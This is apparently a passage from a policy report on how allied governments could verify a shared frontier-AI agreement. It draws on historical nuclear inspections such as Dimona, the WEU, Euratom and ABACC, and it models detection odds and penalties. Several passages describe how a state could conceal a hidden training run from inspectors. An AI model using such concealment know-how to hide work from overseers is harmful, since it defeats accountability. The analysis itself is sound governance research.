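| Military uses | Work for the armed forces on a company's chips | Closed military sites with a limited number of chips | A hidden project could use them |
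| Intelligence sources | Intercepted messages among a model's inputs | Inspectors with high security clearances | Some allies would have few or no inspectors who qualified |
| Customer data | Records of what customers asked a model | Software that removes customers' text | A hidden project could pose as a customer |
| Commercial plans | Messages about prices and release dates | A ban on inspectors working for competitors | Hard to enforce for informal advice |
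| Security weaknesses | Lists of flaws that the company has not yet fixed | Keep the lists from inspectors | They could not judge how safe the weights are |

Military uses are the biggest problem, because a government would have the best excuse for secrecy where it would be most likely to hide a project. The alliance could cap the size of closed sites instead of looking inside, so allied inspectors would only have to count chips. A closed site with 20,000 H100 chips would need about four years to complete a training run at the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. The cap would not stop the site from doing small experiments or running a shared model that was good at AI research.

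Commercial secrets might cause more quarrels among allies than between the United States and China, because allied companies compete openly in the same markets. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both governments would like their companies to catch up with OpenAI. An official who had spent a year reading OpenAI's messages could help either company a great deal without passing on any documents.

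Inspectors would also be a security weakness. If each of the eight other founders sent ten people to an American laboratory, eighty more people could read its code and messages. A Chinese spy would need to compromise only one of them, perhaps in a country with weaker security than the laboratory's. Sharing would not reduce this danger, and the more the members had pooled, the more a single stolen account would reveal.

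Daley (2026) gives the most serious warnings in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. The article considers a US-China agreement to declare all large training runs and let monitors check them. To check them, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

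Even heavily summarised reports could reveal more than intended. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of failures might show how reliable its chips are. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. AI makes such inferences easier, so a government has to consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over today. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

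How much evidence is enough is also partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. No technical expert had worked out either number. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Daley fears that these problems would make each other worse. A state that is afraid of spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the other side more afraid of spying.

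This cycle could begin even among allies, although they would start with less fear. American critics could argue, without accusing Britain of bad faith, that each British copy of an American company's records is another copy for China to steal. Those who wanted to leave the alliance could point to any gap in the evidence and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

Daley recommends slowing the cycle by building monitoring systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and by letting the inspected state check what those systems collected and kept. It is not yet clear that anyone can build such a system for frontier AI and defend it against a capable state.

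Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why promises of discretion would not be enough. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and both sides quietly accepted this. States therefore want proof that a device collects only what the agreement allows. Proving this may mean revealing how the device works, which the inspecting state may itself want to keep secret. Allies could avoid some of this problem by designing the equipment together.

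They could also give the job to a joint inspectorate that saw everything but told governments only whether a member was complying. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the trade-off if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep secrets. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how a powerful member might abuse such a body. An inspectorate with staff from all nine founders would have the same weakness unless it could stop its American or British inspectors from reporting to their own governments.

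### What governments can see today

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is the nearest thing to allied inspection of frontier AI. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. Under voluntary agreements, the major developers give the institute access to models before release so that it can look for dangerous abilities and test safeguards.

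A company can decline to take part, and its government can ask it to decline. In September, for the second time within a month, Anthropic did not submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The Indian Express reports that the institute said in a letter that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. After the White House dropped its objections in October, Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

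The American government now allows developers to give Britain early access but does not require it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, carried by NDTV Profit).

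This kind of access lets the institute establish what a model does when tested. It does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research and never plans to release, and it gives the institute no right to read the company's messages, count its chips or find out what the American armed forces are doing with its technology. The institute could test every public model thoroughly and still not know that a hidden project existed. Companies have probably agreed to this access partly because testers who see only a finished model learn few of the methods behind it. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators at Anthropic the same kind of access as employees would come much closer to whole-lab inspection.

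Some governments want to make outside testing compulsory. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is weaker on mandatory testing but includes companies as well as states.

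ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises what the signers promised. Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their advanced models, disclose known risks, and build in ways to shut the models down. Evaluators will focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signers will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection and improve how they warn each other of serious incidents. Governments also plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might be the most useful promise for exposing a hidden project.

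*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call's commitment to outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacks teeth. The agreement covers companies' models and does not give any government the right to inspect another government's projects.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the first signers as Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies that include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Although ABC Color reports that the leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, their countries are not on the list. Only two of Forethought's nine proposed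 founders, Canada and the Netherlands, had signed even this declaration, though it remains open to others.

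## How allies have shared and inspected weapons technology

Friendly governments have shared and inspected one another's weapons technology since the Second World War, though they have little experience of inspecting one another's AI. The United States and Britain pooled their atomic research, stopped sharing it, and later resumed. American scientists visited an Israeli reactor through most of the 1960s and never noticed the underground plutonium plant at the site. Seven Western European countries let a joint agency count their heavy weapons. Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other's nuclear plants.

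### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain led early research on the atomic bomb, and in 1941 its scientists showed that a bomb was practical. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that year, the British government responded coolly. Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed much help. In December 1942, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), the United States stopped almost all cooperation except on isotope separation, and a new British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal nearly collapsed.

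In August 1943, Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to restore cooperation on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) justifies pooling on the practical ground that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other. Neither would use it against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent.

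The United States and Britain had stricter rules for sharing the more useful knowledge from their atomic bomb project, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson. Members of a joint policy committee and their advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could talk freely to those in the other country working on the same part of the project. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing knowledge about the design and operation of large plants, based on whether it would help finish the bomb sooner. Britain also let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

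In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in the words of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of this agreement, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the British for a photocopy, according to the State Department. Congress knew nothing of either agreement.

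President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a new statement in November 1945, calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American help. According to Arneson, Truman thought the phrase covered only basic science and said nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated willingly on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on information, which benefited Britain. American negotiators also worried that a plutonium plant in Britain would be vulnerable in a war, and that the UN Charter might require them to register a new agreement.

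Congress ended the argument openly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which made it illegal to pass restricted data to any foreign country. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) records no technical cooperation until 1948 and very little until 1955. An AI alliance that promised to share "all relevant knowledge" would invite the same argument over what those words meant.

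Britain still had some leverage, because the United States was short of uranium. In July 1946 the two countries had agreed to split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it needed. When the United States reopened talks in November 1947, four of its five aims concerned uranium. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and in return it agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb. Senators had been appalled to learn of that veto in 1947.

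Britain got rather little for its uranium. Allies who hope to bargain with Dutch lithography machines might do no better.

British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, and several of his colleagues had been at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory. Britain could still use what they knew even if the Americans stopped sending documents. Klaus Fuchs, another scientist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in January 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. His confession helped end talks on restoring fuller cooperation.

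After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, American officials began to see secrecy from Britain as a waste of scarce scientists. Three weeks later, President Eisenhower met Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and promised to ask Congress to change the law. In November, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The following summer, Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it is still in force.

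Sputnik explains the timing better than anything Britain did. But Britain would not have met the condition without its own bombs, and the Americans would have had to share more while learning less in return. Stafford and Trager's model describes the reverse bargain, in which the follower receives knowledge as long as it does no research. An ally that followed Britain's example would start a national AI project partly to have something to trade.

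An ally cut off from AGI would have much less time to regain access than Britain had with nuclear weapons. Twelve years passed between the McMahon Act, which ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain, and the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored it. If a country with AGI cut its allies off for even two years, they might have nothing left that it wanted.

How quickly an ally could catch up without help depends partly on how well the leader keeps its secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that key ideas in AI would leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. British scientists knew the main ideas of the bomb in 1946, but Britain still took nearly six years from deciding to build one to testing it, largely because it had to build the reactors and plutonium plants. Followers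 in AI might similarly know how to build AGI but lack the chips.

### Guests at Dimona

Israel was a friend of the United States in the 1960s, though not a treaty ally. It was building a reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and described the project as peaceful research. A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel, but using that plutonium in a bomb requires a separation plant to extract it. American inspectors therefore had to find out whether Israel had one.

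In December 1960, before the visits began, an American intelligence committee reported that Israel's nuclear project included a separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024) publish the report in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. Yet American analysts wrote later estimates as if Israel had not decided whether to build such a plant. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) call this a mystery, unless officials had kept the finding so secret that only a few people knew of it.

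President Kennedy wanted Israel's reactor inspected twice a year. The interval mattered because, according to a June 1963 memo in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, operators would change the fuel about every two years for research, but about every six months to get as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. Kennedy warned Israel that American support could suffer if it refused. In August, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol agreed to periodic visits but did not commit to the schedule. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought this was about as much as Washington could expect. In a memo to the White House, also in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, he proposed covering the gaps through intelligence work and "a cautious link with the French". But the French, who had supplied the reactor, gave the Americans only partial and misleading information.

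In late 1964 the State Department asked for proper rules that would give its inspectors at least two days at the site and full access to buildings and operating records, and let them measure for themselves what the reactor had produced and check where any plutonium was. Cohen and Burr (2021) report in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* that Eshkol refused because inspection would offend Israeli sovereignty. He said the Americans were to come as invited guests, not as "inspectors". The Johnson administration did not press the point.

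The next team spent ten hours at Dimona on a Saturday in January 1965 but did not see every building. Its hosts ruled questions about buying uranium abroad "outside the scope of the visit". The team still thought it had seen enough to judge the activity at the site, and found no sign of an early weapons programme. Days later a State Department memo, *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* (1965), listed reasons for doubt. Israel had hidden the reactor for about two years, had not allowed time for a thorough inspection, and was buying French missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. The memo also accepted Eshkol's request to postpone the next visit until after the November election.

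The 1966 visit shows that good evidence about declared material can mislead inspectors. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), the three inspectors felt they had complete access and frank answers. Israeli records showed that the site had received 40.96 tonnes of uranium, and the inspectors accounted for 40.98 tonnes, partly by counting pieces and partly from records they thought were almost certainly the originals. They visited a room once set aside for a small separation plant and found it full of air filters. The records also showed that the reactor had run at only 7.8% of capacity over a year, which fitted the story of a research centre with early technical problems.

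The inspectors knew they had not accounted for the 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina. This was about twice as much as they had found at Dimona, and nobody there admitted to knowing where it was. They warned that Israel could run this uranium through the reactor between visits, but they thought it unlikely that their hosts had deliberately deceived them.

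By April 1967 some Americans had information about Dimona that the inspectors appear not to have used. In February, Israeli sources had told the US embassy that a separation plant there was finished or nearly so, and that the reactor had been running at full capacity. If that was true, at least some of the records were false. State Department analysts found parts of this plausible and wanted the next team to look into it. Cohen and Burr could not establish whether the team was told.

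The team asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material, but the Israelis refused, saying that the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling (*Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel*, 1967). The team also asked whether the French firm Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel, and the Israelis said no. The team concluded that no such plant existed or was under construction at Dimona. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

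The plant was at Dimona, six storeys deep. Saint-Gobain had supplied it, and builders finished it around 1965. In September 1963 Eshkol had told senior ministers of a fear that American visitors would find it, and staff spent weeks preparing the site before each visit. The journalist Seymour Hersh, relying on anonymous Israeli sources, reported that they built a fake control room, but the declassified American records do not confirm this. Eight or nine American teams visited between 1961 and 1969 (Cohen and Burr have given both figures), and none found the plant. The public learned of it in 1986 from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona.

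Washington may not have wanted to find a violation. According to Cohen's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020), President Johnson hoped to use the results to reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful. Proof of a weapons programme would have ruined that plan and forced a confrontation with a friendly government. Nothing suggests that the inspectors were insincere. After the last visit, in July 1969, members of the team complained that their government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort", according to a record in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). President Nixon had declined to use deliveries of Phantom jets as leverage. After he met Prime Minister Golda Meir that September, the White House ended the visits.

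Cohen and Burr consider the failure almost unavoidable, given French secrecy and Israel's determination, but they think the rules Eshkol rejected might have given the inspectors a reasonable chance of success. That seems right, because chemical traces are much harder to fake than a tour. In a data centre, the nearest equivalent would be for inspectors to choose records at random and repeat the computations, instead of reading logs the host prepared.

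A large cluster of chips draws so much power that it would be hard to hide. A member would therefore be more likely to label a forbidden project as ordinary research on declared chips, much as Israel told a false story about its reactor, than to build a secret site like Israel's hidden plant. Allies inspecting the United States would be in a weaker position than the Americans were at Dimona. Washington could have withheld aircraft from Israel, but Canada or Japan would be questioning the country that supplied its AI and protected it militarily.

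Israel gave another reason for limiting inspection. Amos de-Shalit, the physicist who hosted the 1966 team, said that Israel would not admit IAEA inspectors because Egypt might obtain the agency's files in Vienna. He suggested inspectors from Euratom or NATO instead, since neither organisation had ties to Egypt, but the team was unsure whether this was an official offer. The argument was convenient for Israel, which had a lot to hide, but Israel did fear an attack on the reactor.

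### Western Europe's arms inspectors

The Western European Union (WEU) inspected its members, who were full military allies, under a treaty. It came out of the Paris agreements of October 1954, which let West Germany rearm and join NATO. France wanted reassurance, so the seven members (Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) accepted limits on their forces on the European mainland and set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check them. West Germany also promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, or certain missiles, ships and aircraft. Because the limits on forces applied to all seven members, West Germany did not face an inspectorate set up for it alone.

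The agency was small. The WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments' *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971) gives a staff of about fifty, some twenty of them weapons experts, who carried out about 850 inspections in fifteen years, or roughly one a week. The work followed a routine:

1. Each year, members filled in questionnaires about their weapons, production, trade and defence budgets.
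2. The agency compared the answers with NATO's annual review, American and Canadian records of military aid, and the press.
3. Teams of three, usually including a national of the country they were visiting, went to depots, military units and factories. They checked the accounts and then counted the weapons, or a sample of them.
4. They reported back to the agency, which had to tell the WEU's council at once about any violation. The council could decide by simple majority.

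The inspectors' reports never left the agency's premises. If an AI alliance wanted its joint inspectorate to keep what it saw secret from member governments, it could copy this rule, though it would have to protect digital records as well as paper.

Inspectors got less access than the founders had promised. A news report of October 1954 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes snap checks with free access to plants and depots on demand, but in practice the agency always gave governments notice. Its powers over private companies depended on a further convention, which the members signed in December 1957 and all had to ratify. Five years later Britain, Belgium and West Germany had ratified it, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, but in 1971 the agency was still waiting for the rest. An AI alliance would need, from its first day, the power to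 enter private companies' buildings.

The agency's most serious gap was in nuclear weapons. In 1960 a British minister told Parliament that it had found no renounced weapons being produced in West Germany (Hansard (1960)). But the agency had no nuclear weapons experts on its staff, according to a parliamentary answer a few years later (Hansard, *Western European Union Armaments Control*), and by 1968 it still did no checks on these weapons (Hansard (1968)). Euratom inspectors covered West Germany's civil nuclear plants, which made the gap less dangerous there.

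France was the main reason for it. Under the treaty, once a mainland member began producing nuclear weapons, the council would decide by majority vote how many it could hold. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and refused to let the WEU supervise its nuclear weapons. The historian Raflik explains in *Arms control* that France considered its deterrent purely a matter of national sovereignty. In an April 1961 memorandum, summarised in CVCE's *Armaments control*, Britain argued that the council did have authority over such stocks. Britain's stocks at home were outside the agency's area, so it could insist on the principle without subjecting them to control.

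The agency did not apply its biological controls either, and the reason is less clear. A plausible explanation is that inspectors could count guns, but would have had to look closely at civilian research to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem with AI.

The larger members found other ways around inspection. Britain had kept its home territory out of the agreement by promising to station troops on the mainland. It then described its depots there as NATO facilities to limit access to them. In 1970 France left fighter aircraft built for Israel out of its declaration. It still had the aircraft because it had embargoed their delivery, but the agency monitored only stocks meant for members' own armies.

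In 1957, France invited German scientists to work with French researchers on weapons. That November, France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret agreement that extended to nuclear weapons. West Germany had promised only not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so the plan was within the rules. The Western European Union heard of it afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear part in 1958. An AI treaty that banned large training runs only on members' own territory would leave the same loophole, because a government could pay for a run at a data centre abroad.

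Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, which was its main purpose. It is hard to know how much of that trust came from the inspections. West Germany turned out not to want to exceed its limits, and took longer than planned to raise even its first twelve divisions, so the agency never faced a determined cheat. The agency considered steady work over many years more valuable than any single inspection, however well equipped, because its inspectors built up records and their hosts got used to them.

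### Inspecting the neighbours' nuclear plants

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was created by a 1957 treaty and has stronger legal powers than the WEU agency had. Its inspectors work for the European Commission. The treaty gives them access at all times to places, records and people connected with nuclear material. If anyone obstructs them, the Commission can seek an order from the European Court of Justice.

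These powers do not cover military work. Inspectors check that owners use material as declared, but they may not follow material that a state is specially processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment after processing. France could therefore belong to Euratom and build bombs without breaking the treaty. The other members could accept this because France was open about having the bomb and Euratom had never forbidden it. If an AI alliance trying to prevent a secret lead adopted a similar exemption, its inspectors would still be unable to check closed military sites.

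When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members, including West Germany, would in effect be inspecting themselves. Under a later agreement, the IAEA checks Euratom's findings and takes part in inspections. Outsiders would have similar grounds to doubt a group of democracies that certified its own AI projects.

Argentina and Brazil were rivals before they inspected each other. Both had military governments in the 1970s, and both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection. As relations slowly improved, Argentina told Brazil about its secret enrichment plant shortly before announcing it in 1983. After civilian governments took over, the presidents began touring each other's sensitive plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for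 Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

Under its rules, Brazil and Argentina send inspectors to each other's plants. Each country's experts know from their own work what such a plant should look like, and each country knows that if it refuses access, the other may do the same. An agreement of December 1991 added the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions, so outsiders do not have to rely on the two countries' word.

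Euratom and ABACC both look for missing nuclear material by comparing a plant's records with what inspectors measure. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure only 102 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

The method becomes less sensitive as plants get bigger. A large commercial plant may separate 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at these plants rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own constant presence. Accounting for chips also becomes less sensitive as the scale grows.

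ABACC also offers a precedent for hiding commercial secrets from inspectors. Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels, saying it wanted to protect their design. In 2004, after a dispute, the IAEA agreed to let inspectors check the pipes and the flow of material without seeing the centrifuges. This works for uranium because inspectors can learn most of what they need by tracking the material that enters and leaves the plant. Measuring the chips and electricity that enter an AI laboratory reveals much less about what its researchers have learned.

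Neither agency has caught a member secretly building a bomb. That record is encouraging, but ABACC's two member governments had largely given up their ambitions to build one before inspections began. Both have also long declined to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would make it easier to look for undeclared sites.

### Equality, access and the will to find out

| Case | How equal the parties were | What inspectors could see | Whether the inspecting side wanted to find a violation |
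|---|---|---|---|
| US-British sharing | Britain had uranium; the US had the plants and the knowledge | No inspections | Not applicable; the US withheld openly |
| Dimona | A superpower visiting a much smaller friend | Guided one-day tours, without instruments | Officials were divided, and the White House lost interest |
| WEU agency | Equal on paper, with large exceptions for Britain and France | Depots and factories after notice; no nuclear sites | France did at first, when it feared German rearmament |
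| Euratom | Equal in civil matters; France also had a military programme | Civil material almost anywhere; no military material | The inspectors had a standing duty to look |
| ABACC | Close to equal | Declared plants, with some equipment behind panels | Each side had a former rival to watch |

Equality between Brazil and Argentina seems to have mattered most in ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Both had nuclear programmes to open and secrets to protect, so neither could easily demand more access than it gave. An AI alliance would look more like the Western European Union (WEU), where the strongest members wrote exceptions for themselves and inspectors spent their time on the members least likely to cheat. The strongest member of an AI alliance, the United States, would also have the most to hide. If it exempted its military and its best laboratories, inspectors could spend years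 checking data centres in Canada and the Netherlands and learn nothing about the places where a hidden project is most likely.

Wide access helps only if a government is willing to accept unwelcome findings. Reports in 1960 and early 1967 gave evidence of a plutonium plant at Dimona, but neither led Washington to demand a real inspection. An ally whose hospitals and armed forces ran on American AI models would have a strong motive to overlook a suspicious computing cluster in Texas. A permanent inspectorate with a duty to report, such as the Western European Union's, would make that harder, because no single government would have to decide whether to raise a suspicion. Washington did act against nuclear programmes in Taiwan and South Korea, so governments do not always overlook what their allies are doing.

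Comparisons with nuclear technology have limits. Belfield points out that AI inspectors have an advantage because one to three companies control many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But inspectors can't detect the theft of model weights by checking for missing material, as they can with plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

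The older inspectorates also had time to improve. Argentina and Brazil took four years to go from the first presidential visit to a joint agency, and the WEU's inspectors were still refining their methods after fifteen years. Israel's plutonium plant stayed hidden for about two decades. An alliance that expected AGI within a couple of years would not have time to start with courtesy visits and ask for more access later.

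## Catching a violation in time and punishing it

Finding a hidden project helps only if the other members can still stop it or make its owner regret starting it. In nuclear arms control, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), by RAND analyst Fred Iklé, argues that the risk of getting caught deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) still treated what happens after detection as the fundamental question about compliance.

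### How much warning allies would need

Suppose inspectors visit once a month and have a 20% chance of finding a hidden project each time. The chance that they miss it *n* times in a row is 0.8^*n*. They would have a 93% chance of finding a project that takes 12 months, but only a 49% chance of finding one that takes three. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how good real inspections would be.

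Under the earlier condition, cheating pays when *qV* > (1 − *q*)*P*, where *V* is the prize for winning alone, *P* is the penalty if caught, and *q* is the chance of succeeding before being caught. If the project always works unless inspectors find it, *q* is the chance that they don't, which is 0.8^*n* for a project lasting *n* months. To remove the gain from cheating, the penalty must be at least *V* × *q* / (1 − *q*). That is 0.069 / 0.931, or about 7% of the prize, for the 12-month project, and 0.512 / 0.488, or slightly more than the whole prize, for the three-month project.

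Allies also need time to agree on a response and carry it out. If that takes three months, anything inspectors find in the last three months comes too late.

| Length of the project | Penalty needed if allies respond at once | If they take one month | If they take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7% of the prize | 9% | 16% |
| 6 months | 36% | 49% | 105% |
| 3 months | 105% | 178% | No penalty is enough |

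In the last case, the cheater has AGI before anyone can act, and may then be too powerful to punish.

The calculation optimistically assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the project. Eight or nine American teams visited Dimona and all missed the plutonium plant, because they looked in the same places under the same rules. If there is a 30% chance that a project is somewhere inspectors never look, its chance of staying hidden for 12 months rises from 7% to 35%, and the penalty needed rises from 7% of the prize to 53%.

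It also assumes that catching a project ends it. If allies can only penalize the cheater while the project continues, the cheater still wins the prize and incurs *P* if caught. The penalty then has to exceed *V* / (1 − *q*), which is 107% of the prize for the 12-month project and 205% for the three-month one. Each figure is higher than before by exactly the value of the prize. A response that stops the work is therefore worth far more than one that only penalizes the cheater.

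MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that no penalty would deter some governments and companies, because they see superintelligence as a source of unlimited wealth and power. MIRI concludes that other states must make projects to build it impossible. The argument may be too pessimistic about allied governments, which have a lot to lose, but it would apply to any leader who thought AGI was within reach and would settle every later dispute.

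A hidden training run would finish sooner with more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If they were equivalent to H100s and all in one place, they could complete a run at Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, before a second monthly inspection. A site with 100,000 would need nearly ten months. The slower run seems much more likely, because *How to Catch a GPU* describes even a site of that size as difficult, though not impossible, to conceal.

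### How the pace of AI shortens the warning

AI research is also getting faster, so a project that once took a year may now take much less time. Measurements from 2026 consistently show a speedup, but they differ on its size.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of its models after the first stage of training, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at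 the new one.

The sevenfold figure probably overstates the change, because the slow years were not as slow as they look. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this measure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests of finished models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks this year as in previous years. About 80% of that acceleration could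 be due to greater use of AI in research and development.

If a hidden project that used to take 12 months also went twice as fast, it would take six, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from 7% of the prize to 36%. If it went seven times as fast, it would take less than two months, leaving inspectors time for only one visit, and the penalty would have to be four times the prize. Governments are not getting faster at the same rate. An alliance could compensate by inspecting more often. If it kept to monthly visits, each would need a 59% chance of detecting a three-month project, instead of 20%, to keep the penalty at 7%.

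Delaying the step from one model to the next would also gain time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists Kaplan's suggested safeguards, which include auditors based inside the companies and a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build its successor. At a declared site, a one-month wait would give inspectors that long to examine each model before it could speed up research, but a government with an undeclared site would ignore the rule there.

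### What members could do to a cheater

Members would have several possible penalties, but most would have little immediate effect on a project that already had its chips and staff.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | How fast | Cost to the punisher | Effect on a running project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | The US for most designs; Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for manufacturing, memory and equipment | Days to order, months to matter | Lost sales, perhaps permanently | Little at first |
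| No access to models | The country where the provider is | Hours | Lost revenue and trust | Slows it if it used those models |
| Trade restrictions | Members with large markets, mainly the US and the EU | Weeks to years | Higher prices and retaliation | Almost none |
| Expulsion | The other members together | Weeks or months | Loss of the member's money and chips, and of any right to inspect it | None |
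| Closing shared data centres | The host, or anyone with a working switch | Minutes to hours | Honest work stops too | Stops only what runs there |
| Public exposure | Any member | Hours | May reveal how the evidence was obtained | None directly |

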